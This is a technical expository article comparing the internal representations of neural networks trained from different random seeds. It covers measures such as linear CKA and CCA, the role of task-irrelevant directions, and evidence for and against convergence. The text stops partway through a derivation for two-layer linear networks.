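# How far independently trained neural networks agree once task-irrelevant directions are set aside

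## What it means for two networks to represent the same thing

An artificial neural network passes an input, such as an image or a piece of text, through a series of layers to produce an output. Each layer is a set of units, and each unit computes one number from the numbers in the previous layer, using weights that training adjusts. Training starts from random weights and usually goes through the examples in random order. A single number, the seed, determines both the starting weights and the order. Two networks trained identically except for the seed often perform equally well, but the same input can produce quite different activity in their hidden layers, which are the layers between input and output.

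Researchers have disagreed about how fundamental this difference is. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, noted that earlier work had found little similarity between the intermediate layers of such networks, and proposed a measure on which the layers did match. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, pointed out that the popular measures still gave conflicting answers. The question matters to anyone who studies the inside of one network and hopes the findings apply to others, and to neuroscientists who compare artificial networks with brains.

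Some of the conflict comes from the measures themselves, and the rest concerns what a comparison should cover. A network can carry information its task doesn't need. If two networks differ only in that surplus, it seems fair to say that they agree on everything that matters. Testing this idea requires defining "agree" and "surplus", neither of which has a single obvious definition.

### A layer's activity as a cloud of points

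Recording the activity of a layer's $p$ units on $n$ inputs gives a table with one row per input and one column per unit. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde et al., 2023) defines this table as the layer's representation. Each row is a point in a $p$-dimensional space, so the table describes a cloud of $n$ points. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of units, and a subspace is the set of all combinations of several such directions. Features of the input need not correspond to single units, and on one account a layer can hold more features than it has units by storing them as overlapping directions (superposition). The readout is the part of the network that turns the representation into the output. For the last hidden layer, it is one matrix of weights, and for an earlier layer, it is all the remaining layers.

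Two networks with the same outputs may still have dissimilar representations, so comparing outputs is not the same as comparing representations. Klabunde and colleagues observe that if the outputs differ, the representations must also differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference.

Comparing two networks unit by unit, unit 1 with unit 1 and unit 2 with unit 2, fails because later weights can undo many changes to a layer. Let $X$ be the layer's table of activity and $W$ the next layer's weights, so that the next layer receives $XW$. If we replace $X$ by $XA$, where $A$ is any invertible matrix, and $W$ by $A^{-1}W$, the next layer still receives $XAA^{-1}W = XW$, so nothing downstream changes. The matrix $A$ may reorder the units, rotate the cloud of activity vectors or stretch it along one direction.

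In a purely linear network, the earlier layers could always have produced $XA$. Many networks, however, use ReLU units, which output zero whenever their summed input is negative. A rotation would generally require negative activity, which these units cannot have. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) lists changes that do leave a ReLU network's output exactly as it was, including reordering the units of a layer, and multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number while dividing its outgoing weights by the same number.

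### Five measures and what they disregard

A similarity measure therefore needs invariances, which are changes to a representation that do not affect the score. In the formulas below, $X$ and $Y$ are the activity tables of two networks for the same inputs, with each column's mean subtracted. The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and the nuclear norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values.

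| Measure | Formula | Changes that leave it the same |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | $\dfrac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$ | Rotating, reflecting or reordering units; rescaling all units by one factor |
| CCA (mean squared) | $\dfrac{1}{p_1}\sum_i \rho_i^2$ | Any invertible linear transformation |
| RSM correlation | $\mathrm{corr}(XX^\top, YY^\top)$ | The same as linear CKA, if dot products measure similarity |
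| Procrustes distance (squared) | $\min_Q \lVert XQ-Y\rVert_F^2 = \lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*$ | Rotating, reflecting or reordering units |
| Linear regression ($R^2$) | $1-\dfrac{\min_B\lVert X-YB\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X\rVert_F^2}$ | Any invertible linear transformation of the predictor $Y$; for $X$, the same changes as linear CKA |

Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment) adds up the squared covariances between every unit of one network and every unit of the other, then divides so that the largest possible score is 1. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the two networks' centred responses to the same inputs, with one row per input, then $XX^\top$ holds the dot product between the first network's responses to every pair of inputs. Neuroscientists call this table a representational similarity matrix, or RSM. Kornblith and colleagues showed that multiplying the two networks'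 RSMs entry by entry and summing gives exactly $\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2$, so linear CKA also measures whether pairs of inputs that produce similar responses in one network do so in the other.

RSM correlation compares two networks by correlating the entries of their representational similarity matrices (RSMs). The entries of a centred dot-product RSM average zero, so the correlation over all of them equals linear CKA. The two measures differ when researchers leave out the diagonal or use another similarity function, and the invariances of RSM correlation then depend on that function.

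CCA (canonical correlation analysis) finds the weighted combinations of units, one from each network, that correlate most strongly with each other, then the next best pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The correlations are the $\rho_i$, and $p_1$ is the number of units in the smaller layer. Procrustes distance instead rotates one cloud to match the other as closely as possible (the matrix $Q$ in the formula) and measures the remaining gap, so 0 means a perfect match. Ding and colleagues also removed differences in overall scale by first rescaling both clouds to norm 1, which puts the squared distance between 0 and 2. Linear regression, the only asymmetric measure of the five, predicts each unit of one network from all the units of the other, and its score is the share of variance explained.

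The contrast between CCA and linear CKA matters most for what follows. Split each cloud into principal components, which are uncorrelated directions in order of variance. Let $u_X^i$ be the pattern of the $i$-th component over the inputs, scaled to length 1, and $\lambda_X^i$ its share of the cloud's squared size. Then

$$\text{CCA}=\frac{1}{p_1}\sum_{i,j}\langle u_X^i,u_Y^j\rangle^2,\qquad \text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_X^i\lambda_Y^j\langle u_X^i,u_Y^j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_X^i)^2}\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda_Y^j)^2}}.$$

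CCA and linear CKA add up the same overlaps, but CCA weights them equally while linear CKA weights them by variance, so a few high-variance directions can determine the linear CKA score.

Which is right depends on whether the scale of a direction belongs to the representation. The algebra above supports CCA, because a following linear layer can reverse any invertible linear transformation. Kornblith and colleagues objected that scale affects training, since gradient descent learns first along the high-variance directions, and that networks trained from different seeds develop similar large principal components. They also proved that once a layer has at least as many units as there are input examples, a measure with CCA's invariance gives every full-rank representation the same score.

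Linear CKA, however, can change when a unit's activation is multiplied by a positive constant, even though a ReLU network's output stays the same if the unit's outgoing weights are divided by that constant. Linear CKA can't ignore this rescaling and still be stricter than CCA, because a measure that ignores both rotation and the rescaling of single units must ignore every invertible linear transformation, as CCA does.

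### Three networks that compute the same function

A small example shows how the measures behave. Take two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, uncorrelated and each with variance 1. The task is to output $x_1$. Three networks each have two hidden units and solve the task perfectly:

- Network A has hidden activity $(x_1,\,0)$ and reads out the first unit.
- Network B has hidden activity $(x_1,\,3x_2)$ and also reads out the first unit.
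- Network C has hidden activity $(x_1+2x_2,\,x_2)$ and a readout with weights $(1,-2)$, which gives $x_1+2x_2-2x_2=x_1$.

The numerator of linear CKA between A and B is 1, because the only nonzero covariance between their units is that of $x_1$ with itself. A's covariance matrix has norm 1. B's units have variances 1 and 9, which gives a norm of $\sqrt{1+81}\approx 9.06$, so A and B score $1/9.06\approx 0.11$. C's units have variances 5 and 1 and covariance 2, which gives a norm of $\sqrt{34}\approx 5.83$, so A and C score $1/5.83\approx 0.17$. The nonzero covariances between B's units and C's are 1, 6 and 3. Their squares sum to 46, so B and C score $46/(9.06\times 5.83)\approx 0.87$.

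| Pair | Linear CKA | CCA | Squared Procrustes distance, clouds at norm 1 | $R^2$, first from second | $R^2$, second from first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.11 | 1 | 1.37 | 1 | 0.10 |
| A, C | 0.17 | 1 | 1.18 | 1 | 0.17 |
| B, C | 0.87 | 1 | 0.14 | 1 | 1 |

(For CCA, A counts as having one direction, because its second unit never varies.)

All three networks compute the same function, yet linear CKA between pairs ranges from 0.11 to 0.87. The high score, between B and C, is no more trustworthy than the low ones because it mostly reflects $x_2$, which the task doesn't use. $x_2$ accounts for nine tenths of the variance in B and five sixths of the variance in C. When $x_2$ is held at zero, every network's activity becomes $(x_1, 0)$ and every pair has a linear CKA of 1.

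This pattern makes it attractive to set irrelevant directions aside. But it was easy to tell which directions were irrelevant here because only one of the example's two inputs matters.

### Four meanings of "task-irrelevant"

Start with the input. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, use the word nuisance for a variable $n$ that affects the input $x$ but carries no information about the target $y$: the mutual information $I(y;n)$ is zero. A representation $z$ is sufficient if it keeps everything the input tells about the target, $I(z;y)=I(x;y)$, and minimal if it keeps as little about the input as a sufficient representation can. For a sufficient representation they proved that

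$$I(z;n)\le I(z;x)-I(x;y),$$

so the surplus information in the layer caps what it can hold about any nuisance. In the example $x_2$ is a nuisance (provided it is independent of $x_1$ and not merely uncorrelated with it). The layer in A is sufficient and minimal; B and C have layers that are sufficient only. A test of sufficiency alone would pass all three, which is why *When sufficiency is insufficient* (2025), a paper on networks that encode probabilities, treats minimality as a separate requirement.

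For linear networks, Braun and colleagues divide the input space more finely, into directions the task needs, directions that vary in the data but do not help with the task, and null directions, along which the training inputs never vary. For example, if the corner pixels are black in every training image, the directions corresponding to those pixels are null. Weights on those pixels do not affect the network's output on the training data, so they can take any value.

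"Task-irrelevant" can also describe hidden directions that have no effect on the readout. In B this is the second unit. In C it is the direction $(2,1)$, because the readout weights $(1,-2)$ multiply it to zero. This is also the direction in which $x_2$ moves the activity. Irrelevant input content and unused hidden directions are easy to confuse. The second unit of C carries only $x_2$, yet the network needs it to cancel the $x_2$ in the first unit. Without it, the output becomes $x_1+2x_2$, a worse guess than zero, and even a refitted readout could recover only a fifth of the target's variance. Braun and colleagues show that such cancelling terms are a general feature of the possible solutions in two-layer linear networks.

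Researchers often use a looser criterion and count a direction as irrelevant if removing it barely changes performance. Ding and colleagues ran a similar test on the language model BERT. They deleted principal components from its last layer, smallest first, and trained a linear classifier on the rest to judge the sentiment of sentences. With about 55% of the components gone, accuracy had fallen from 80% to 75%. Whether a five-point drop is small enough to ignore is a judgment call. BERT was also not trained to predict sentiment, so the test is weak evidence of which components its own output depends on. And deleting the smallest components first makes sense only if they matter least, but in B the larger component is the useless one.

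For hidden layers, the most workable definition combines parts of both meanings. A direction is task-irrelevant if the activity varies along it over the data, but one can remove it and refit the readout without changing the trained output. A direction along which the activity never varies, like the second unit of A, is a null direction, and removing it changes nothing on this data.

The last meaning concerns not directions but changes to the input that leave a network's hidden activity or output unchanged. Network A gives identical hidden activity for any two inputs with the same $x_1$. In B and C the hidden activity changes with $x_2$ but the output does not, so the three networks share an invariance at the output but not at the hidden layer. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) tested for shared invariances in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*.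 Starting from random pixels, they altered an image until one network represented it almost exactly as it represented a real photograph, then used linear CKA to check whether a second network also represented the two images similarly.

For two ResNet18 image classifiers trained from different seeds, ordinary linear CKA on the real images was 0.97, but the shared-invariance score was only 0.61 in one direction and 0.56 in the other. The networks represented the real images similarly but agreed much less about which changes to an image to ignore. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand small hostile changes to its input, raised the shared-invariance score above 0.93. The scores of 0.61 and 0.56 do not contradict the CKA of 0.97, because the altered images lie far from anything in the training set, in a part of the input space where the task placed no demands on either network.

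### When nothing is irrelevant

Suppose now that the task is to output both $x_1$ and $x_2$. One network has hidden activity $(x_1,x_2)$ and another has $(x_1,5x_2)$, with a readout that divides the second unit by 5. Both are perfect, neither carries any surplus, and there is no direction to remove. CCA is 1. Linear CKA is

$$\frac{1^2+5^2}{\sqrt{1^2+1^2}\,\sqrt{1^2+25^2}}=\frac{26}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{626}}\approx 0.73.$$

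That is lower than the 0.87 for B and C, which matched mainly on irrelevant content. The two networks here differ only by the rescaling of one unit, which later weights undo exactly.

Removing irrelevant directions therefore does not settle whether two networks agree. The answer also depends on whether it matters how strongly each network expresses the remaining directions. Someone who prefers CCA will call these two networks identical. A defender of linear CKA can reply that the second network would behave differently under noise or further training, since $x_2$ dominates its activity, and that this is a real difference in how it represents the inputs even if it does not yet affect the output.

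### The triviality problem

A more serious problem with keeping only what the readout uses is that this leaves only the output, rewritten in the coordinates of the hidden layer. Suppose the final readout is a matrix $W$, so that a hidden state $h$ gives the output $\hat y = Wh$. The part of $h$ that affects the output is its projection onto the row space of $W$, which equals $W^{+}Wh = W^{+}\hat y$, where $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$. If two networks have equal outputs, these projections are therefore linearly related, and CCA between them will be 1 however differently the networks computed those outputs.

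The perfect agreement among A, B and C was an example of this. When the target is a single number, only one direction remains after the task-irrelevant ones are set aside, and two perfectly correlated one-dimensional point clouds also score 1 on linear CKA. The networks agreed perfectly because all three solve the task, so their agreement gave no further information about them.

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this for language models in *All or None*. Such a model gives the next token $y$ after a text $x$ a probability proportional to $\exp(f(x)^\top g(y))$, where $f(x)$ is the last hidden representation of the text and $g(y)$ is a vector for the token. Probabilities must sum to 1, so only differences between token vectors affect them, and only part of $f(x)$ enters the dot products with those differences. Two models assign the same next-token probabilities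 after every text exactly when these effective parts, for texts and for tokens, are matching invertible linear transformations of each other. The hidden layers may have different widths. Outside the effective part, one model's representation can be an arbitrary distortion of the other's.

The number of task-irrelevant directions in the final layer depends on the number of outputs. A classifier with ten classes has at most nine independent differences between class vectors, so at least 55 dimensions of a 64-unit final layer don't affect its predictions. Kornblith and colleagues found that two such networks trained from different seeds shared a subspace of roughly 10 dimensions in a 64-unit layer just before the output, about the number of classes in their data. Equal outputs alone would produce a shared subspace of about that size, so the result is weak evidence of any deeper agreement. By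 contrast, the language model GPT-2 has some 50,000 tokens and a hidden width of roughly a thousand units, depending on the model's size, so its token vectors can easily span the whole last layer, leaving no directions to set aside.

The guarantee requires exactly equal outputs. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that nearly equal outputs are not enough. They construct two classifiers. In the first, the points for each class form a cluster near that class's readout vector. The second shuffles the same vectors among the classes and moves each class's cluster to its new vector. If the vectors are long, both classifiers assign nearly all probability to the same labels, and lengthening the vectors brings the average gap between their predicted probabilities (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) as close to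 zero as one likes. But for a suitable shuffle, no linear transformation turns one arrangement of clusters into the other.

The same paper reports trained image classifiers that perform similarly well but have clearly dissimilar last layers, apparently for this reason. The networks still differ in the tiny probabilities they assign to wrong answers, which hardly affect the loss. In synthetic experiments, wider networks were more similar to one another, both in these fine details of their outputs and in their representations.

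Networks trained from different seeds never have exactly equal outputs, so agreement at the last layer is slightly informative, but a high score is easiest to get there. In earlier layers, where several nonlinear layers still follow before the output, equal outputs do not guarantee a linear match, so finding one would be informative. Stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trained layer, is an attempt to test for such a match.

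## The view that trained networks agree on what the task needs

Some researchers expect networks trained from different seeds to agree because they share the same training examples, objective and architecture. The architecture makes some ways of processing an input much easier to learn than others. If the task is hard, few of these ways solve it, so training has to arrive at one of the few. On this view, the seed still affects whatever the task leaves open, such as the order of the units or the handling of surplus information, but it has little influence on the computation the task requires.

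The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins use the name "contravariance principle" for the idea that the harder a task is, the less its solutions can vary. A recent version, *Contravariance Theory* (2026), claims that minimal solutions to hard tasks align strongly. Some restriction of this kind seems necessary, because a network can solve even a very hard task and still carry content the task doesn't need, as networks B and C did above.

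Trained networks could agree because of the task, or because of the data and architecture alone. If the task causes the agreement, networks should grow more alike as they learn to solve it, and networks trained on different tasks should have less in common. If the data and architecture are enough, agreement should appear early in training and persist when the task changes. The difference matters because directions that networks share only due to the data may be irrelevant to the task.

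### Matching single units

In an early comparison, *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers from different seeds on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each network had five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5, in which every unit applies one small filter at all positions of the image, followed by three ordinary layers. All four networks were between 58.65% and 58.84% accurate.

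The simplest possibility was that the networks had learned the same units in a different order. To check, Li and colleagues correlated every unit in one network with every unit in the same layer of another, over the validation images and all positions. They first paired each unit with the unit it correlated with most strongly, even if several units shared a partner. They also made a second pairing that used each unit only once and maximised the sum of the correlations.

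| Layer | Units | Share with no partner correlated above 0.5 | Error when predicting each unit from all units of the other network |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% | 0.170 |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% | 0.372 |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% | 0.434 |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% | 0.478 |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% | 0.484 |

In conv1, the best pairs of units correlated almost perfectly and the worst at about 0.3. By conv4, hardly any unit had a close match. Using mutual information, which also measures nonlinear dependence, made little difference, and seven of the eight best pairs in conv1 stayed the same.

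A unit often had a much worse partner under one-to-one pairing than when partners could repeat. Li and colleagues suspected that this happens because networks use different numbers of units to represent the same content. If one network covers a subspace of human faces with six units and another with five, one of the six must be paired with an almost unrelated unit.

Li and colleagues therefore dropped the one-to-one requirement and predicted each unit from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. In conv2 an average of 2.5 units were enough, with almost no loss of accuracy. In conv1 a somewhat stronger penalty left 4.7 units per prediction and raised the error from 0.170 to 0.235. In the deeper layers even unpenalised predictions were poor. The strongest penalty gave errors of around 0.5 in every layer, so predictions for conv4 and conv5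 were barely better than none. They couldn't tell whether those layers really differed or whether training the prediction weights had gone wrong.

Their last method matched groups of units in one network with groups in the other. They linked units from both networks whose correlation exceeded a threshold, then used spectral clustering to cut the resulting graph where its links were weakest. In one cluster, four units from the first network and three from the second all responded to green objects. Li and colleagues concluded that networks learn some features reliably and others only sometimes, and that groups of units in different networks span the same small subspaces even though the individual units differ. The evidence for shared subspaces comes mostly from conv1 and conv2.

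Features that did recur could also differ in strength. A conv2 unit for horizontal lines had an average activity of 121.8 in one network, while similar units in two others averaged about 27. Linear CKA is sensitive to such differences, but CCA is not.

### Matching groups of units

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, gave the idea of a shared subspace an exact definition and got a much less favourable result. Let $z_v$ be the list of unit $v$'s responses to all inputs. A group of units $X$ in one network and a group $Y$ in another form a match with tolerance $\varepsilon$ if

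$$\operatorname{dist}\big(z_x,\operatorname{span}(z_Y)\big)\le\varepsilon\,\lVert z_x\rVert\quad\text{for every }x\in X,$$

and the same holds with $X$ and $Y$ exchanged. In words, a weighted sum of the units in either group has to reproduce every unit in the other, up to a relative error of $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.5$ the other group must account for at least 75% of each unit's squared activity.

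Combining two matches gives another match, so every pair of layers has a single largest match. Wang and colleagues find it by starting with all units and deleting any that the other network cannot reproduce within the tolerance. Each deletion leaves fewer units to reproduce the others, so they repeat the check until there are no more units to delete. The similarity score is the fraction of units that remain.

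Wang and colleagues trained five networks from different seeds for each of several designs, on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The score was very low for most convolutional layers and almost zero in deep networks. Layers near the output sometimes matched well, which they attributed to the networks having nearly the same outputs. Layers near the input also matched fairly well, which they attributed to the shared images and the small number of parameters in each early filter. Even these layers contained very few small matching groups, so the agreement did not come from single units or small sets of units with the same role.

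This result is weaker evidence against convergence than it seems, because the criterion penalizes networks for differing in directions the task doesn't need. Take three uncorrelated signals $s$, $p$ and $q$, each with variance 1, and a task that needs only $s$. Network D has hidden units $(s+p,\;s-p)$ and network E has $(s+q,\;s-q)$. Both can output $s$ exactly by averaging their two units. But no linear combination of E's units can reproduce the $p$ in D's units, which leaves a relative error of $\sqrt{1/2}\approx 0.71$. At any tolerance below that, the algorithm deletes every unit and the score is 0. Linear CKA and CCA both give 0.5, because the networks share one of their two directions.

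A unit that mixes shared and private content fails the test, even if the shared part matches exactly. The near-zero scores therefore rule out that most units have equivalents in other networks, individually or in groups, but they don't rule out a shared set of directions that cuts across units. Wang and colleagues left open whether the networks learn different representations or subspace matching is a poor measure of similarity.

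### Finding the corresponding layer

Kornblith and colleagues responded to such findings with a test based on relative rather than absolute similarity. If two networks of the same design go through similar stages of processing, the fifth layer of one should resemble the other's fifth layer more than the other's fourth or sixth. They trained ten small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different seeds and, for each layer, picked the most similar layer in each of the other networks.

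| Measure | Corresponding layer found, convolutional networks |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| CCA after dropping the smallest principal components | 15.1% |
| CCA (mean squared) | 10.6% |

CCA did about as well as picking a layer at random. But every measure did far better than chance when Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on ten English-to-German translation networks that used the Transformer, the design behind current language models. Mean squared CCA found the corresponding sublayer in 88% to 95% of cases and linear CKA in 74% to 96%, depending on where in the sublayer they recorded the activity.

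The test is based on the assumption that corresponding layers should match, so it can't by itself show that CKA is the better measure. Still, linear CKA has no information about a layer's position, and it could hardly succeed 99% of the time unless networks from different seeds went through a similar sequence of representations. This doesn't show that corresponding layers are very similar, since a layer can be closer to its counterpart than to any other layer and still differ from it in most directions.

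Kornblith and colleagues compared the networks one principal component at a time. In other layers, as in the layer before the output described earlier, the two networks shared a few strong directions but differed in many weak ones. This would explain why linear CKA found the corresponding layers and CCA did not. It fits the convergence view well, provided the strong directions are the ones the task needs.

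### Scoring every direction for universality

Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, made this kind of direction-by-direction comparison on a much larger scale. They scored every principal component of every layer they sampled, rather than giving each pair of layers one score. Their basic set was 20 ResNet-18 image classifiers, trained from different seeds on Tiny ImageNet, with 36,596 components in total.

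The procedure has four steps:

1. For each image and each channel, keep only the largest activation at any position. This discards where in the image something appeared.
2. Find the principal components of each layer from about 72,000 photographs, and compute their values on 872 further photographs.
3. Predict each component $d$ of one network from the activity of another network $m$ by ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights. The predictors come from all sampled layers of network $m$ together. The accuracy $r_{d,m}$ is the correlation between predicted and actual values on images the regression did not use.
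4. Take the median over all the other networks as the component's universality, $U_d=\operatorname{median}_m r_{d,m}$.

A component that every other network can reproduce scores close to 1, and one that appears in a single network scores close to 0. The scores covered the whole range, but most components were idiosyncratic, with scores near 0, and only a small subset was highly universal. Chen and Bonner found highly universal components at every depth they examined, not just in the early layers.

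Chen and Bonner then ran the same regression with the human brain in place of the second network. The predictors were fMRI responses from the visual cortex of eight people who had looked at the same 872 photographs. Universal components were much easier to predict from brain activity than idiosyncratic ones. Hardly any component was easy to predict from the brain but absent from other networks. When they kept only the ten, or even the five, most universal dimensions of each network, the usual RSM-based similarity between network and brain rose slightly.

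Twenty untrained ResNet-18s also had some dimensions in common, because photographs have regular statistics that random filters pick up. But these dimensions were far less similar to brain activity than the universal dimensions of trained networks. Chen and Bonner also took the last layer before the output in nine networks trained on different tasks, mapped the images by their 100 most universal dimensions, and compared the distances between images with the distances between their written captions. The two sets of distances correlated at 0.35, and the images fell into groups such as people, animals, food and sports. For the 100 least universal dimensions, the correlation was 0.00, with no visible grouping. For the universal dimensions of untrained networks, which mostly reflected broad gradients of light, it was 0.03.

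Most directions differ between seeds. But counting directions is a poor measure of how much of the activity differs, because it gives every component the same weight, however little of the variance it explains. High-variance components usually had high universality, although some of the top ten in a layer scored as low as components ranked in the hundreds. A low score can also result from the regression, which had only about 700 images per fit and roughly 1,800 components from each network. With so few images, it may miss faint content, or content spread over many units, even when another network contains it.

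A larger gap in the evidence on task-irrelevant directions is that Chen and Bonner compared the components with brain activity and captions, not with what the classifiers use. The idiosyncratic components appear meaningless, which would be expected if networks trained from different seeds differ only in directions the task doesn't need. Confirming this would require removing those components and checking that the network still classifies as before.

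### Stricter mappings, training time and unfamiliar images

Part of the agreement might come from the flexibility of regression. In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) compared three increasingly flexible mappings between networks trained from different seeds: a permutation of the units, a Procrustes rotation and an unrestricted linear mapping. For each mapping, they reported the correlation between the mapped activity of one network and the actual activity of the other. The networks were four convolutional image classifiers (ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG16 and VGG19) trained on ImageNet and on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes.

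Alignment was highest in the earliest layers and fell with depth under all three mappings. Kapoor and colleagues say it stayed above 0.5 in the deeper layers, but the permutation scores fell to between 0.2 and 0.3 in each network's least aligned layer. Chen and Bonner found no such decline. One likely reason is that their regressions could use every layer of the other network, so a direction that appeared in one network's tenth layer and another's twelfth still counted as shared.

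The linear mapping did only slightly better than Procrustes, so rotation alone accounted for most of what a linear mapping could recover. This means that the networks had similar directions and expressed them with roughly similar strength, which is a stronger form of agreement than CCA requires. The result holds mainly for high-variance directions, because both mappings minimise squared error and those directions contribute most of it.

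Permutations did surprisingly well for such a strict mapping. Kapoor and colleagues tested whether the individual units mattered by randomly rotating one network's activity before looking for the best permutation. In ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, the highest layer score fell from 0.72 to 0.58 and the lowest from 0.20 to 0.15. The rotation preserves all the geometry, so the drop must mean that single units partly correspond across networks. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, showed no comparable effect.

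The result on training time is harder to reconcile with the idea that the task forces agreement. Nearly all of the final alignment was present after the first epoch (one pass through the training data), long before accuracy levelled off. Kapoor and colleagues infer that most of it comes from the shared input statistics and the architecture rather than from the eventual solution to the task. However, an epoch of ImageNet contains enough labelled examples for the networks to learn a good deal about the task. Gradient descent also learns along high-variance directions first, so later training could rearrange lower-variance directions that the task needs without changing the Procrustes score much.

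Kapoor and colleagues also showed the ImageNet networks 17 sets of images unlike those in the training data. The networks' early layers stayed closely aligned, but their deeper layers became less aligned the more the images differed from the training data. The low shared-invariance scores that Nanda and colleagues found with artificially altered images fit this pattern. Both results are consistent with convergence on familiar images, but they restrict the claim to inputs like those the networks were trained on.

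### Beyond seeds

Two well-known statements of the convergence view extend beyond networks that differ only in their random seed. In *Zoom In*, Chris Olah and colleagues (2020) made three speculative claims about neural networks. One of them, universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. The paper's examples included curve-detecting units, which appeared in several image classifiers of different designs. Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024) went further in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposing that networks trained with different objectives, data and even modalities, such as images and text, are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality".

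Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect trained networks to converge on similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. And deep networks favour simple solutions, which narrows the choice further. As evidence, they reported that more capable models scored as more similar to one another, including when language models were compared with vision models. Later work has disputed how to calibrate those scores.

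Both statements imply that networks differing only in their seed should agree too, since such networks have more in common than a language model and a vision model do. The results of Li, Wang and Kornblith and their colleagues described above all concern seeds, as do Kapoor and colleagues' findings on single units. Even strong agreement in those experiments wouldn't establish either statement, because the core the networks share could be specific to one architecture.

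Chen and Bonner repeated their analysis on 19 ImageNet classifiers with different architectures and on nine ResNet-50s trained for different tasks, such as classifying objects, recognising rotated images and solving jigsaw puzzles. The pattern was nearly the same as for networks trained from different seeds, with many idiosyncratic components and a few universal ones that resembled brain activity. This is good evidence that the networks share a common core, but it makes it harder to claim that the task determines that core. If a network trained on jigsaws and a network trained on object labels share a direction, either both tasks need it or photographs tend to produce it whatever the task. Together with the early alignment that Kapoor and colleagues found, this suggests that the data and architecture matter at least as much as the particular task.

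### What removing the irrelevant directions should do

Suppose two networks differ only in their seed. Let $X$ and $Y$ be their activity at the same hidden layer, and let $P_X$ and $P_Y$ be projections that keep only the task-relevant directions of each. If the networks differ mainly in task-irrelevant directions, as the convergence view holds, $XP_X$ and $YP_Y$ should be markedly more similar than $X$ and $Y$, and the discarded parts should have little in common. In networks D and E, removing $p$ and $q$ raises linear CKA from 0.5 to 1.

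That example is as trivial as the agreement among A, B and C, so a fair test must use a layer well before the output. It also needs a control that removes the same number of directions, with about the same variance, chosen without regard to the task. Otherwise agreement could rise just because the weak and noisy directions are gone.

The forecast is less certain under the data-driven version of the view, because photographs may induce some shared directions that the task never uses. Removing all the directions the task doesn't use would then remove some agreement along with the disagreement, and the score could stay level or even fall. If the score stays low once only task-relevant directions are left, the networks must differ in how they represent content that the task needs.

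## The view that a task leaves the representation largely free

Braun and colleagues argue that solving a task, even as well as possible, constrains a hidden layer so little that two networks with identical outputs can arrange the same inputs in almost unrelated ways. They prove this for a network simple enough that one can write down all of its solutions. Their work gives reasons to doubt the convergence view's prediction that two networks should look more alike once their task-irrelevant directions are removed.

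### Every solution of a two-layer linear network

The network turns an input $x$ into hidden activity $h=W_1x$ and then into an output $\hat y=W_2W_1x$. Without a nonlinearity, the network can only compute a linear function, but many pairs of weight matrices have the same product, so the hidden layer can still vary. Training minimises the mean squared error over a set of examples. As long as the hidden layer is not narrower than both the input and the output, every local minimum of the error is also a global one. The solutions are then exactly the weights that satisfy

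$$W_2W_1\Sigma_{xx}=\Sigma_{yx},$$

where $\Sigma_{xx}$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and $\Sigma_{yx}$ holds the covariances between targets and inputs. This holds for any training data and any learning algorithm.

The best linear map from inputs to targets is $\Sigma_{yx}\Sigma_{xx}^{+}$. Its singular value decomposition $USV^\top$ separates it into input directions (the columns of $V$), strengths (the diagonal of $S$) and output directions (the columns of $U$). Let the columns of $A$ be an orthonormal basis for the space that the training inputs span. Three projections then divide any input into three parts:

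$$P_r=VV^\top,\qquad P_i=AA^\top-VV^\top,\qquad P_u=I-AA^\top.$$

$P_r$ keeps the relevant input directions. $P_i$ keeps the irrelevant ones, along which the data vary but which get no weight in the best map. $P_u$ keeps the null directions, along which no training input has any component. An irrelevant direction may still correlate with the target because it correlates with a relevant one, but it adds nothing to the prediction. The number of relevant directions, $r$, cannot exceed the number of outputs, so a linear network with ten outputs has at most ten, however varied its inputs are.

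Braun and colleagues prove that every solution has the form

$$W_1=Q\sqrt S\,V^\top+\Gamma_1P_i+\Gamma_2P_u,$$
$$W_2=U\sqrt S\,Q^{+}+\Psi+\Gamma_3(I-HH^{+}),$$

where $H$ is the hidden activity on the training inputs, with one column per input. The terms do the following:

- $Q\sqrt S\,V^\top$ carries the relevant part of the input into the hidden layer. $Q$ can be any matrix with $r$ linearly independent columns, and it sets the strength of each relevant signal and the angles between them.
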